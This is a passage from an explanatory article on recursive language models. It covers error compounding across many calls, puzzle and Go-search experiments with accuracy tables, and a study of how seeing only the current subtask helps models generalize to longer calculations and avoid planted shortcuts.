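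The theorem also assumes that every call is correct. If each call independently had a 0.9999 probability of being correct, 10,000 necessary calls would all succeed with probability 0.37, and 100,000 would almost never all succeed. Yang and colleagues reply that an equally long chain of reasoning in one context has the same weakness, and that discarding a call's working at least keeps the errors in it from reaching other calls. A wrong answer is still returned to the call that requested it. In Wang's experiments, allowing deeper recursion led current models to make redundant calls and format errors, so the theoretical benefit of depth is weak evidence of what such models do in practice.

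Yang and colleagues tested recursion on two problems where the right division was known. In the first, a model had to decide whether a set of conditions, such as "either Alice joins or Carol does not join", can all be true. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to assume that one person joins, call itself on the remaining problem, and try the opposite if that failed. On 100 puzzles at each level, it got 98 percent of the easy ones right, 95 percent of the medium ones and 64 percent of the hard ones. It had not been trained on hard puzzles. GPT-4o got 48.8 percent of the hard ones right, about what guessing would get (50 percent). GPT-4o had no training for these puzzles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion. The system split only the reasoning, since every call had the complete original puzzle in its context.

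The second test is fairer. Three versions of a very small model learned to search for a forced win in Go on a board of four by four, from the same examples:

| Version | Correct searches, usual length | Correct searches, longer than in training | Longest context in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One growing record | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| One record, with finished parts shortened to results | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
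| Recursive calls | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

A search counted as correct only if the model predicted every token of it, given the correct text before that token. The longer searches averaged almost 10,000 tokens in the recursive version. Although the contexts were tiny, the model got only 38.5 percent of these searches right. If errors were spread evenly, that rate would mean the model predicted about 99.99 percent of individual tokens correctly.

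### Why seeing less can help a model learn

The large gap on longer searches suggests that recursion affects what a model learns as well as how much it can compute. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues examined this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* by training small models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model learned from the full record of these steps, while another saw only the current subtask, such as square(4), and passed its answer back.

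On expressions like those in training, the recursive model needed fewer examples, but the full-record model caught up once it had enough. The theory predicts no large difference here, because a model that reads the full record can pick out the part that belongs to the current subtask and ignore the rest. This lengthens the rule it has to learn by only a constant factor.

The results changed completely when calculations were longer than in training, where the longest had 595 tokens:

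| Length relative to the longest in training | Recursive model | Full-record model |
|---|---|---|
| half to equal | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| over 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible digits, 10 percent is about what guessing would achieve. Yang and colleagues attribute this result to shortcuts in the full record. In one test, they arranged the training examples so that a number from deep inside the calculation always equaled the final answer. The full-record model scored 100 percent on such examples. When the researchers broke the link, it got 7.0 percent right and gave the number from inside the calculation in 92.7 percent of cases. The recursive model, which had no access to that number when it produced the final answer, got 87.3 percent right. Across six planted shortcuts, the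 full-record model scored between 0.3 and 14.7 percent and the recursive model between 86.0 and 99.7 percent. Yang and colleagues chose shortcuts that lay outside the current subtask, so the test favors recursion by design. A shortcut within the subtask could have misled both models.

A theorem describes when this happens, assuming that training finds the shortest rule that fits the examples. If some rule that reads the full record is shorter than every rule that reads only the current subtask, it must answer some subtask differently depending on the surrounding text. Otherwise, it would work just as well on the subtask alone, and would be one of the rules that are supposed to be longer.

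A model that sees only the subtask can't make this mistake, because once it has learned to answer a subtask, it gives the same answer inside any larger problem. It can still fail on new kinds of subtask. On the longest calculations, some subtasks were longer than any in training, and the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4 percent.

The guarantee also depends on the subtask containing everything that determines its answer. The subtask square(4) meets this condition because its result is the same in every expression, but choosing which details in a chapter to keep can depend on later chapters, as it does with the stopped clock.
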